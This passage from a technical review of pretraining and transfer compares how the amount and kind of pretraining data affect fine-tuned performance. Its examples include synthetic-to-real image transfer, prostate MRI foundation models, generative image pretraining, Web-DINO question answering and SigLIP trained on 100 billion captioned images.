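| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Lowest loss, 100 examples | Lowest loss, 1,000 examples | Irreducible loss E |
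|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies from a fictional world | 2.57 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.91 | 1.37 |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 1.66 | 1.57 | 1.37 |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 2.68 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.76 |

For the invented biographies, the pretraining term had shrunk to at most about 0.05 by the end of pretraining, while the gap was 2.57. More pretraining would therefore have helped very little, but more biographies would have helped a great deal. For the mathematics papers, the gap is so small that more examples would hardly help.

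The cat genome is the dataset least like ordinary text, but its gap is small, so the gap does not simply measure how different two kinds of data are. Barnett attributes the small gap to the genome having little structure for the model to learn, which leaves little for pretraining to miss.

Four of the five datasets are text, none contains images, and Barnett tested only one size of model. The evidence from images is older. Barnett took the formula from Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, who pretrained ResNets on computer-generated pictures of 3D objects and fine-tuned them on small samples of real photographs. For a fixed number of real photographs, their results closely followed

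test error ≈ D · n^−α + C

where n is the number of generated pictures and C is the floor set by the transfer gap.

The error floor, C, was lower for larger networks and for networks pretrained on more varied scenes, with more objects and changing light and backgrounds. Adding surface textures to the objects raised the floor, perhaps because the networks then learned to recognise objects by texture instead of shape. Mikami and colleagues recommend estimating C from a few small runs. If C is higher than the error a developer can accept, generating more pictures of the same kind will not reduce the error enough, and the developer would do better to change the pictures or use a larger network.

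They used at most 1.28 million pretraining images and only ResNets, so their results give no estimate of the gap for JFT. But *EvoLM* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models. After the same fine-tuning, the accuracy of a model with a billion parameters rose from 8% with 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining text to 15% with 80 billion, but only to 17% with 320 billion. At that point, a larger model still brought clear improvements.

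### Medical images

Gains from pretraining can also be small because the pretraining task was the wrong kind. In *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two networks on prostate MRI scans, each pretrained on scans from roughly 4,400 to 5,000 patients or examinations. ProFound had learned to fill in hidden parts of a scan, and ProViCNet to distinguish regions of a scan with the help of marked lesions.

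The researchers fine-tuned both networks on five tasks and measured how much each network's features changed, taking a small change as a sign that the task suited the pretraining. For both networks, the gains over a model designed for the task were largest on the tasks where the features changed least, with a correlation stronger than −0.8. ProFound did 20.7% better than the specialised model at correcting distorted scans and 15.9% better at sharpening blurred ones. But at grading how suspicious a scan looked, it scored 0.634, compared with 0.620 for the same network trained from scratch. With 148 test patients, that difference amounts to two patients at most.

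Each correlation is based on only five tasks, and Huang and colleagues did not vary the amount of pretraining. Their results show that an unsuitable pretraining task can limit the gain, but they don't show whether ten times as many scans would have raised the grading score.

The benefit of pretraining depends on the kind of image as well as the kind of task. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) compares networks pretrained on everyday photographs, chest X-rays, chest CT scans and retinal scans, then fine-tuned to read chest X-rays. Pretraining on X-rays helped, but pretraining on less closely related medical images could give worse results than pretraining on ImageNet.

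### Naming a picture and completing one

Two downstream tasks can need different amounts of pretraining data even when they use the same images. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on JFT-300M to predict each image one pixel at a time. They tested the networks on ImageNet with a linear probe, and on completing a picture from its top half. At each level of compute, they compared networks of several sizes, training the smaller ones on more data to keep the compute equal.

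For classification at 32 × 32 pixels, the best network size grew with compute C as C^0.56 and the best amount of data as C^0.44. For completion, the exponents were 0.49 and 0.51. With ten times the compute, the best amount of data is therefore about 2.8 times as large for classification and 3.2 times as large for completion.

By the fitted trends, at a budget of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, classification needs 4.1 billion images and a network of 40 billion parameters, while completion needs 16.4 billion images and 10 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues write that data must grow three to five times faster for completion. This overstates the difference between the trends' exponents, but it better describes how many images each task needs at a given budget.

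At the larger budgets, increasing image resolution from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels improved classification only slightly but made completed pictures clearly better. ImageNet accuracy alone would have given little reason to use the higher resolution.

The trends are reliable within the range tested. The researchers predicted 46.39% ImageNet accuracy for a run with five times more compute, and the network reached 46.41%. The projection to 10²⁴ operations goes thousands of times further, and the networks were only given images of 64 × 64 pixels or smaller.

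### Questions about pictures

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, asked whether networks trained on images alone do worse than CLIP at answering questions about pictures because they lack captions or because their training images differ. They trained the Web-DINO networks on 2 billion web images without captions, froze each network, connected it to a language model and asked questions from 16 benchmarks, including some that require reading text, charts and documents. Their tests also show how ImageNet accuracy and other abilities change as networks and training grow. The table shows the results, and its counts of images seen include repeats. All scores run from 0 to 100 except the depth error, where lower is better.

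| Parameters (billions) | Images seen (billions) | ImageNet | Questions, average | Text and chart questions | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 84.7 | 49.0 | 23.3 | 46.6 | 0.364 |
| 7 | 2 | 86.0 | 53.9 | 31.4 | 49.1 | 0.380 |
| 7 | 4 | 86.3 | 54.4 | 35.6 | 47.4 | 0.416 |
| 7 | 8 | 86.5 | 55.2 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 0.491 |

ImageNet accuracy rose more slowly but did not stop rising. The larger network gained 1.3 points on ImageNet and 4.9 on the questions, but ImageNet accuracy was already high, so it had less room to improve. If everything short of 100 counts as error, the larger network removed 8.5% of the errors on ImageNet and 9.5% on the questions. Going from 2 billion to 8 billion images removed 3.7% on ImageNet and 3.0% on the questions. On average, then, gains in question answering did not continue much beyond gains on ImageNet.

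Text and chart questions improved much more, with the extra training on images removing about 12% of the errors. ImageNet's photographs mostly show objects, so its score barely reflects reading ability. At the same time, the network got worse at outlining objects (segmentation) and estimating depth. Segmentation scores fell 7 points with a simple classifier but only about 2 with a more elaborate one, so some of the information was still there but harder to extract. Siméoni and colleagues found a similar decline in segmentation during DINOv3's training, while ImageNet accuracy rose.

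The kind of image again mattered more than the number. Fan and colleagues kept only the 1.3% of their images that contained charts, tables or documents, and trained a network with 2 billion parameters on them repeatedly. Its score on text and chart questions rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above the 36.1 of a CLIP model of the same size that had trained on all 2 billion images with their captions. Networks trained on ImageNet alone averaged about 46 on the questions whether they had 1 billion or 5 billion parameters, so a larger network could not make up for what ImageNet lacked.

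### A hundred billion captioned images

The clearest case of gains that ImageNet accuracy doesn't capture comes from *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), in which Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SigLIP models on 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion captioned web images. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, with the smaller datasets repeated, so the comparison isolates the effect of having more distinct images.

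When the pretraining data grew from 1 billion to 10 billion images, the largest model's error on ImageNet, without any training on ImageNet's labels, fell from 29.6% to 25.6%. At 100 billion images it fell only to 24.9%. Across the usual benchmarks, the increase from 10 billion to 100 billion made no statistically significant difference.

The larger dataset helped much more when the task was to tell where a photograph came from, given ten labelled examples per place. On Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from around the world, the error fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. The larger dataset also helped with languages that are rare on the web, such as Telugu. Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to uncommon subjects that appear often enough to learn from only in a very large collection. When the model had to name the household items instead of their origin, the error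 fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%.

Developers often use CLIP to discard images that match their captions poorly, because this tends to raise scores on the usual benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that this filtering also removes some of the cultural variety, even from a collection of 100 billion images. A developer who judged the filter by ImageNet accuracy could therefore lose some of the benefit of the larger collection.
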